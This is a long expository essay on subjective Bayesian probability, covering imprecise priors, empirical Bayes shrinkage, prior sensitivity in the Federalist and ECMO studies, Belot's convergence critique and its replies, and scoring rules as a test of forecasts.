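Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, abandoned the search for a single correct prior. His example is a closed bag of coloured marbles whose contents are unknown. As Bernard (2006) describes it in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the problem is to find the probability of red on a later draw.

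With the same bag and the same draws, the probability that the next marble is red under a uniform prior depends on how people sort the marbles. If the categories are "red" and "not red", it is 2/8, or 0.25. If they are red, blue and green, it is 2/9, and with a fourth category for any other colour it is 2/10.

Walley uses a set of priors at once. For a coin, the set contains every Beta(a, b) with a and b positive and adding up to a fixed number s, usually 2. After r heads in n tosses, the predictions in the set run from r/(n + s) to (r + s)/(n + s). For 7 heads in 10 the range is 0.583 to 0.75, and for the doctor's 0 in 10 it is 0 to 0.167. The predictions from all three priors in the table at the start of the section fall inside these ranges. For one red marble in six draws, Lee, in the documentation of a software package, gives 0.125 to 0.375, and this range is the same however finely people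 sort the other colours.

Somebody who reasons this way would buy the ticket on toss 11 for less than 58.3 cents, sell it for more than 75 cents, and decline to trade in between. De Finetti's procedure doesn't allow this, because he made people name one price at which they would either buy or sell. But Walley's version fits the vague opinions that de Finetti did not address in his reply about the unknown prior. Before the first toss the range is 0 to 1, which slides from NC State (2022) describe as almost vacuous. Its width shrinks to 0.167 after ten tosses and to 0.002 after a thousand.

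*Exchangeability* (de Cooman, 2011) presents a version of de Finetti's theorem for a person who has highest buying prices instead of exact probabilities, and who thinks that swapping the order of the results makes no difference worth paying for. In effect, a set of mixing distributions replaces the single F. De Cooman suspects de Finetti would have liked this formulation, partly because it doesn't need countable additivity.

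Somebody still has to choose s. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with failures that disable several backup components at once. It finds that with s = 2, opinions change too fast when the count is zero, and argues for using a range of s as well. If s can be as high as 10, the upper limit after 0 in 10 rises from 0.167 to 0.5. The set also leaves out the priors of many reasonable people, including Martin, who had handled many bent coins and gave heads a probability of 0.518 after 7 in 10.

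Walley's model also fails if there is any chance, however small, that somebody records the wrong side of the coin. Because the model is meant to exclude no prior opinion, its set includes priors concentrated as close as one likes to θ = 1, and these act like dogmatic priors. A person with such a prior can attribute every recorded tail to error, so the upper limit stays at 1 however long the record. The lower limit stays at 0 for the matching reason, and nobody learns anything from the tosses.

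### Priors learned from similar cases

The statistician with 100 bent coins went wrong because she treated the results from the other coins as irrelevant to each one. If she judges the coins exchangeable, as well as the tosses of each coin, then 70 heads in 100 single tosses are evidence about bent coins in general. De Finetti's theorem then applies to the coins as well as to the tosses. Each coin has its own θ, and the values of θ behave like draws from a distribution that results from the other coins help her estimate. Her prior for the next coin is therefore based partly on data.

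Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave the best-known demonstration in the 1970s. They took 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict each player's batting average (hits divided by times at bat) for the rest of the year. The obvious forecast is the average so far. But the 18 averages had a variance of about 0.0049, and luck alone would have produced about 0.0043 if every player had been equally good. Most of the spread was therefore noise. Efron and Morris pulled every player towards the group's average of 0.265, using a formula due to Charles Stein and Willard James that here kept only 0.212 of each player's distance from it:

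estimate = 0.265 + 0.212 × (player's average − 0.265)

Some of the results:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Ellie Rodríguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

The estimates were closer than the raw averages for 16 of the 18 players, and the raw averages had about 3.5 times the total squared error. Rodríguez was one of the two exceptions. For Clemente, who really was an exceptional hitter, the estimate was too low by about as much as the raw average was too high.

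In de Finetti's terms, each player's prior is equivalent to about 167 imaginary at-bats with a batting average of 0.265, and both numbers were estimated from the 18 players' own records. Anyone who looked at the same records and judged the players exchangeable would have reached a similar prior. Where such records exist, estimating the prior from them seems to be the most convincing answer to the charge that priors are arbitrary.

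Estimating a prior from a group requires a judgement about who belongs in it. Pitchers bat far worse than other players, so including some would pull the estimate for Clemente towards an average that has little to do with him. The forecaster must also choose a prior for the group's average and spread, although this choice matters little with enough players. The method can't help when there are no comparable cases, as with von Mises's question about Napoleon.

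### What changing the prior does to real conclusions

In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a Bayesian study of the *Federalist* papers, the essays of 1787–88 that urged New York to ratify the American constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had claims to twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace counted ordinary words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about 0.2 times. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve. The weakest case was No. 55, where the word counts favored Madison by about 80 to 1, so even a historian who started at 10 to 1 for Hamilton would finish at 8 to 1 for Madison.

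They needed priors for how often each man used each word, and they tried several. De Finetti repeated their conclusion, which he took from Cornfield, that the choice of prior matters, but not very much once the prior is close to a distribution suggested by a fair amount of data. They therefore thought the difficulty of choosing priors was a poor objection to Bayes' theorem.

The model for the data mattered much more. Their simpler model, the Poisson, treats a writer as equally likely to use "upon" at every point in the text. But writers use words in clumps, and a model that allows for this, the negative binomial, roughly halved the logarithms of the odds, which would turn odds of a million to one into about a thousand to one.

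The word "upon" shows the difference between changing the model and changing the prior. In a disputed paper of 2,000 words, we would expect Hamilton to use it 6 times and Madison 0.4 times. If the paper never contains it, the odds for Madison on the Poisson model are e^5.6, or 270 to 1. If clumping doubles the variance of the counts, the odds fall to about 49 to 1. If the model stays Poisson, a reader might instead have begun by expecting Hamilton never to write "upon", as firmly as if they had read 5,000 words of his without meeting it. Given the roughly 94,000 words of Hamilton's known writings in the study, that reader would still put his rate at 2.85 per 1,000 and the odds at 200 to 1.

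Mosteller and Wallace found that the choice of data model made a larger difference than the choice of prior. This should make Clara uncomfortable, since frequentists choose a data model too and are not usually accused of subjectivity for it. It doesn't help subjectivists much either, because Cornfield promised agreement only among people who have different priors but share a model.

Clinical trials usually have far less data for each question. The EOLIA trial, published in 2018, tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, on 249 patients with very severe lung failure. Within 60 days, 44 of the 124 patients assigned to ECMO had died (35%), against 57 of the 125 assigned to standard care (46%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the death rates ran from 0.55 to 1.04. This range includes 1, which would mean equal death rates, so by the classical standard the trial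 had not shown a benefit.

Ewan Goligher and colleagues reanalysed it the same year under a range of priors. A reader with almost no prior opinion would put the probability that ECMO lowers mortality at 96%, a strong sceptic at 88%, and a strong enthusiast at 99%.

A rough calculation shows why the sceptic ends up so close to the others. The logarithm of the observed ratio is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.16, so it lies 1.6 standard errors below zero. Suppose the sceptic's prior carries as much weight as a second trial of the same size that found no difference. Combining this prior with the data halves the estimate and divides the standard error by √2. The new estimate is still 1.1 standard errors below zero, which gives a probability of 87% that ECMO helps.

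The three readers agree much less about how much ECMO helps. Goligher and colleagues also calculated the probability that ECMO cuts the death rate by at least a third, which ranged from 0% to 48% across the same range of priors. For a patient with no other option, ECMO is the better choice under any of these posteriors. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for the machines and specialist staff needs to know the size of the benefit, and data from 249 patients were not enough to make the sceptic and the enthusiast agree on that.

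## Does agreement amount to objectivity?

Data from more patients would probably have brought the ECMO sceptic and the enthusiast into agreement. Cornfield thought such agreement expressed the objectivity of science, and de Finetti thought science could have no other kind of objectivity. But a patient needs a good figure, and close agreement does not guarantee one.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

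Anna and Ben consider only θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, and give 0.7 prior weights of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Suppose that the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time:

| Record | Anna's probability of heads next | Ben's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.600 | 0.540 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.588 | 0.533 |
| 600 in 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.504 |
| 6,000 in 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Their opinions have merged, but both are wrong by 0.1. Anna started at 0.6, the coin's exact frequency, and 10,000 tosses at that frequency have moved her away from it. They are wrong whether or not θ exists, because anybody could make money by buying heads tickets from either of them at 50 cents.

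In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about people whose shared model leaves out the truth. Their posterior weight collects on the least bad candidate. If the coin lands heads with frequency f, the badness of a candidate q is

f log(f/q) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − q))

This is how much probability the candidate q loses per toss, on a logarithmic scale, compared with a candidate that matches the frequency. When f is 0.6, the formula gives 0.0201 for q = 0.5 and 0.0226 for q = 0.7. The small difference accumulates, and after 10,000 tosses the odds on 0.5 against 0.7 have grown by a factor of about 40 billion.

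If two candidates are equally bad, people's opinions may never settle. Suppose Anna and Ben allow only 0.3 and 0.7, with the same prior weights as before, and the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. After 10,000 tosses, the probability that this difference is at least ten is over 90%. Anna and Ben will then both be at least 99.9% sure of a wrong value, 0.7 if heads are ahead or 0.3 if tails are. If the lead later reverses, they will change their minds together.

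Flora, whose prior is flat, would have found the frequency of 0.6. But she and Martin share a broader assumption, that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. If the results come in long runs, as in the game of red or blue, they will agree about the next toss, but both will ignore how the last toss helps predict it.

### Certainty of finding the truth

If Bayesians could be sure of finding the truth, their agreement would be a good sign, since people who have all found the truth must agree. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 seems to offer this assurance. Philosophers often use a related theorem, which Paul Lévy proved in 1937. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando explains it for any question that an endless series of observations would settle.

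Before any toss, Flora gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that the long-run frequency of heads is above 0.6. Her probability rises to 0.70 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, 0.98 after 70 in 100, and more than 0.9999 after 700 in 1,000. According to the theorem, she must be certain from the start that her probability will tend to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

The proof starts from the fact that she can't expect the next toss to raise her probability on average, so her successive probabilities behave like prices in a fair game. Suppose she thought they might swing forever between values below 0.4 and above 0.6. She could then plan to buy a ticket on the claim whenever its price was below 0.4 and sell it whenever the price was above 0.6, and expect to profit without limit. A fair game rules this out, so she must give endless swinging a probability of zero and expect her probability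 to settle somewhere.

It remains to show that Flora's credence in the claim about the long run settles on the right value. She can approximate that claim as closely as she likes by a claim about the first N tosses, such as "more than 60% of them are heads", if she makes N large enough. After N tosses she will know whether the finite claim is true, so she will very probably be almost sure, and right, about the long run. This step relies on countable additivity.

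Every probability in the theorem is Flora's own. Dora, who rules out frequencies above 0.6, is equally certain that she will find the truth, but she won't if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Even someone who is sure that θ is exactly one third can be certain of finding the truth. Zaffora Blando accepts that the theorem offers no external guarantee, but values it for showing that a coherent person cannot consistently doubt that they will learn from experience.

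Clark Glymour (1980), John Earman (1992) and other philosophers thought this made the theorem much less important than its admirers supposed. Belot (2013) sums up their complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity*, that Bayesians' certainty that their own opinions will reach the truth does not guarantee that they will.

### Belot's charge of pride

In "Bayesian Orgulity", whose title uses an old word for pride, Belot argues that the convergence theorem counts against Bayesianism. He accepts that for an ordinary coin, any prior that gives weight to every region of possible biases leads to the truth. His argument concerns questions that no finite record can settle.

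Suppose Nora watches a machine that may be faulty. She gives a probability of 0.5 to its tossing fairly for ever. Otherwise, she thinks, it tosses fairly until it jams, after which it produces only heads, and it has a 0.1 chance of jamming before each toss. Her question is whether the results will be all heads from some point on. Here is how her probability for "yes" changes during one awkward record:

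| Latest results | Nora's probability that it will be all heads from some point on |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| One tail | 0.474 |
| Then two heads | 0.556 |
| Then one tail | 0.396 |
| Then three heads | 0.574 |
| Then one tail | 0.301 |
| Then four heads | 0.597 |

The record can continue like this forever, with longer and longer runs of heads between the tails. The true answer is "no", because the tails never stop, but Nora keeps returning to "probably yes". By the theorem, she assigns probability zero to the set of all such records.

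Belot shows that, in another sense, these records are the normal case. If two players take turns adding blocks of results to one endless record, the second can always reply with enough heads to bring Nora's probability above one half and then a single tail to bring it below, so the second player can make her change her mind infinitely often. Mathematicians call a set of records "typical" if the second player can always force the record into it. The records on which Nora fails are therefore typical, although she is certain that she won't fail. Any coherent opinion that obeys countable additivity must give failure a probability of zero. Belot concludes that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesians because they rule out "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

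### The replies to Belot

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues apply the same idea of typicality to an ordinary coin. On every turn of the game, the second player can add a hundred times as many heads as there are results so far, then a hundred times as many tails as there are results by then. The frequency of heads will then swing forever between values near 1 and values near 0, so in a typical record it never settles. But everybody with an exchangeable opinion is certain that it will settle. If it were immodest to be certain that a typical event won't happen, every exchangeable opinion would be immodest, including the belief that a coin is fair. Cisewski and colleagues call this standard self-defeating, because people who meet its stricter version are certain in advance that the frequency will swing as widely as possible, and no evidence could change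 their minds.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply misses Belot's point. Belot says only that people should be allowed to give typical failures some probability, not that they must. De Finetti argued against countable additivity in the same way. He thought the axiom was too strict because it forbids anyone to think a lottery over all the whole numbers is fair, though he didn't require anyone to hold that opinion.

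Dropping countable additivity answers both complaints. Nielsen and Stewart prove that, without it, any set of coherent prices for finite runs of tosses is compatible with an opinion that gives every typical failure a positive probability. A subjectivist who, like de Finetti, does not require the axiom can therefore be as modest as Belot wants without changing the price of any bet that could be settled.

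The philosopher Adam Elga had proposed this way out using a pair of coins. One behaves as if θ were 0.9 for any finite number of tosses, but has a long-run frequency of 0.1. The other does the reverse. Elga argued that somebody unsure which coin they have expects to be misled. If the long-run frequency is 0.1, the record will eventually show about 10% heads, and they will conclude that they have the other coin. Cisewski and colleagues object that this person is sure that the switch in the coin's behaviour always lies beyond any toss they will see, and so gives the misleading records a probability of zero. They also change the example so that both coins look fair over any finite run. The person's probability for each coin then stays at 0.5 whatever happens. This is modest, but a poor model for a scientist because it rules out learning.

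Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, objects that nobody ever observes an endless record. He treats infinite sequences as a convenient stand-in for long finite ones, and argues that a person who has seen all of a finite record knows the answer to every question about it. He also doubts that topology, the branch of mathematics that defines "typical", should constrain degrees of belief. Nielsen and Stewart sympathise, and say that a convincing version of Belot's argument would have to explain when confidence should follow typicality.

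This seems to me the weakest point in Belot's case. Nothing in the two-player game suggests that a real machine would behave like the second player, who reads Nora's opinions and acts to frustrate them. But the exchange is awkward for anyone who wants to base objectivity on convergence. Countable additivity gives them a guarantee of convergence but also forces them to be confident, and if they give it up so that they can be modest, they need some other reason to expect success. De Finetti's best course is still to rely on Diaconis and Freedman's finite bounds.

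Recent work has concentrated on which guarantees survive. Zaffora Blando identifies classes of questions for which Bayesian success is typical as well as certain, and shows that sufficiently complex classes always contain questions for which it is not typical. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, refute a 2021 theorem that gave two conditions as necessary and sufficient for a strong kind of convergence when probabilities are only finitely additive. In this kind of convergence, any chosen accuracy is reached within a fixed number of observations, outside one small set of exceptions. Khan and colleagues construct an opinion that meets both conditions but doesn't converge in this way. They take no side on Belot's argument, but their result means that followers of de Finetti don't yet have an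 exact account of which opinions carry this guarantee.

### Agreement within a group

*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) makes a more cautious claim than de Finetti's, calling agreement between people "arguably, our best available proxy for objectivity". A proxy can be misleading, so it matters how the agreement came about.

Gillies has proposed a kind of probability between the personal and the objective, which he calls intersubjective. It belongs to a group that has reached a consensus, and he supports it by extending the Dutch book argument. Suppose Anna and Ben share a bank account. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, she prices the heads ticket at 63.9 cents and he prices it at 57.3. An opponent can buy a ticket from Ben, sell one to Anna, and take 6.6 cents from the account however the coin lands. Anna and Ben can prevent this by talking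 and settling on one price. People who share an interest and can communicate therefore have a reason to agree.

The argument doesn't determine which price they should agree on, since a shared price of 2 cents would protect the account from this opponent as well as a shared price of 60 cents. The argument also gives a group a reason to agree before it has any evidence.

A community may reach its consensus in this way without noticing. Suppose Martin has trained ten apprentices, who all now hold his prior, Beta(50, 50). After 7 heads in 10 tosses, all ten give heads a probability of 0.518. They agree perfectly, but they already did before the first toss. Flora and Tess started 0.3 apart and were only 0.04 apart after 70 heads in 100. The tosses explain most of Flora and Tess's agreement but none of the apprentices'. An outsider who learned only the final opinions might still be more impressed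 by the apprentices' agreement. A profession can reach the same kind of consensus if its examiners fail candidates with unusual opinions, or if dissenters leave.

Cisewski and colleagues suggest a better way to judge a consensus. They ask how large the set of conjectures is, how wide the range of rival opinions is, and which records would lead the rivals to agree on the truth after updating. They cite the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued in 1877 that science settles disputes better than stubbornness does because it lets observation decide them. By this test, the apprentices' consensus counts for little. Flora, Tess and Martin do much better, because they began with different opinions and any long record would bring their predictions together. But the test can't reveal an assumption that all the rivals share.

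### Scoring forecasts

De Finetti's scoring rules offer another standard. Dawid stresses that de Finetti thought one forecaster could be better than another. The best-known rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails.

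The rule rewards honesty. If a person's real probability is p and they announce q, they expect to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

The Brier rule also gives people a reason to be coherent that doesn't involve betting. Ben once priced heads at 0.70 and tails at 0.45. As forecasts, these have a total penalty of 0.2925 if the coin lands heads and 0.7925 if it lands tails. Had he lowered both by 0.075, so that they added up to 1, the penalty would have been 0.2813 or 0.7813. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens.

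Now suppose that a coin lands on the same side as last time in 70% of tosses, and on the other side in 30%. Half of all the tosses are heads. Flora and Martin have seen 10,000 of them and, since they think the order irrelevant, both give heads a probability of 0.500. Gita disagrees with them. She gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever side came up last. Over the next 1,000 tosses, 700 of which repeat the previous result, Flora and Martin each pay 0.25 per toss. Gita pays

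0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Two people who started with very different priors now agree completely, but Gita, who dissents, forecasts better than both. Dissent doesn't help in itself, though. If Gita had given a repeat a probability of 0.95, her penalty would have been about 0.27 per toss, higher than theirs.

Dawid's work on calibration shows where Flora and Martin go wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, the average forecast matches the frequency of the event. Flora and Martin are calibrated over all the tosses, because they say 50% and half the tosses are heads. Dawid's stronger sense of calibration also requires a match on the occasions picked out by any computable rule that uses only the forecasts and the earlier results. They fail this test on the tosses that follow a head, where they say 50% but the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

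Bayesians are certain of becoming calibrated, just as they are certain of convergence. Dawid proved this about calibration in 1982. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Belot replies that every forecasting method fails to be calibrated on typical records, in his sense of "typical". No method can be calibrated for every possible record, because it might snow on exactly the days when the forecaster puts the probability of snow below one half. The forecasts would then be too low on every snowy day and too high on every other day. Belot admits that this need not trouble a practical statistician. Flora and Martin were certain of being calibrated, but anyone with a list of the tosses can see that they aren't.

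Unlike agreement, scores can count against a mistaken consensus, and anybody can compute them from the forecasts and the outcomes. Choosing a scoring rule still takes some judgement, because different proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nine events out of ten occur, and one forecaster gave each a probability of 0.99 while another gave each 0.75. The Brier rule puts the first ahead, with an average penalty of 0.098 per event against 0.113. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This puts the second ahead, with 0.40 against 0.47, because it penalises near-certainty much more heavily when it turns out wrong.

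A good score also concerns the past, and for de Finetti no record could prove Gita's opinion true. In 1974 he wrote that every probability depends on an objective component, the known facts, and a subjective one, the opinion about unknown facts that someone forms from the known ones. Gita's score adds to the known facts. Whether it should make Flora trust her about the next toss is again a matter of opinion, though few people would hesitate to trust her.

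### Separate virtues

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015; final version 2017) propose that statisticians avoid the words "objectivity" and "subjectivity" where they can. They replace "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of how an analysis depends on its context. An analysis can have all of these virtues at once, whereas the old words exclude each other.

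On this scheme, agreement is one virtue among several. Flora and Martin reach consensus about the coin that tends to repeat itself, but their opinions correspond poorly to observable reality. The doctor who publishes three answers about patient 11 is transparent and aware of other perspectives, but has not reached consensus. A field in which everyone adopts Jeffreys's prior is impartial in one sense, but it may ignore relevant knowledge about the case in hand.

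Gelman and Hennig don't think priors are uniquely subjective. Choosing which data to collect and which model to fit also takes judgement, as Mosteller and Wallace found with the word "upon". Gelman and Hennig want statisticians to explain such choices and, where possible, tie them to evidence that others can check. So Martin should support his Beta(50, 50) prior with records of the bent coins he has handled, not just say that he believes it.

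They admit that the virtues can conflict. Consensus may suppress other perspectives, and they regard dissent as essential to scientific progress. Sometimes, they write, people can agree only that several points of view are legitimate. In de Finetti's account, by contrast, remaining disagreement means that science has so far fallen short of effectual objectivity.

The list doesn't include weights for the virtues, so statisticians still have to judge how much each should count when they conflict. In Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, one discussant agreed that objectivity involves much more than the choice of a prior, but doubted that new terms would make the role of judgement clearer to everyday users of statistics.
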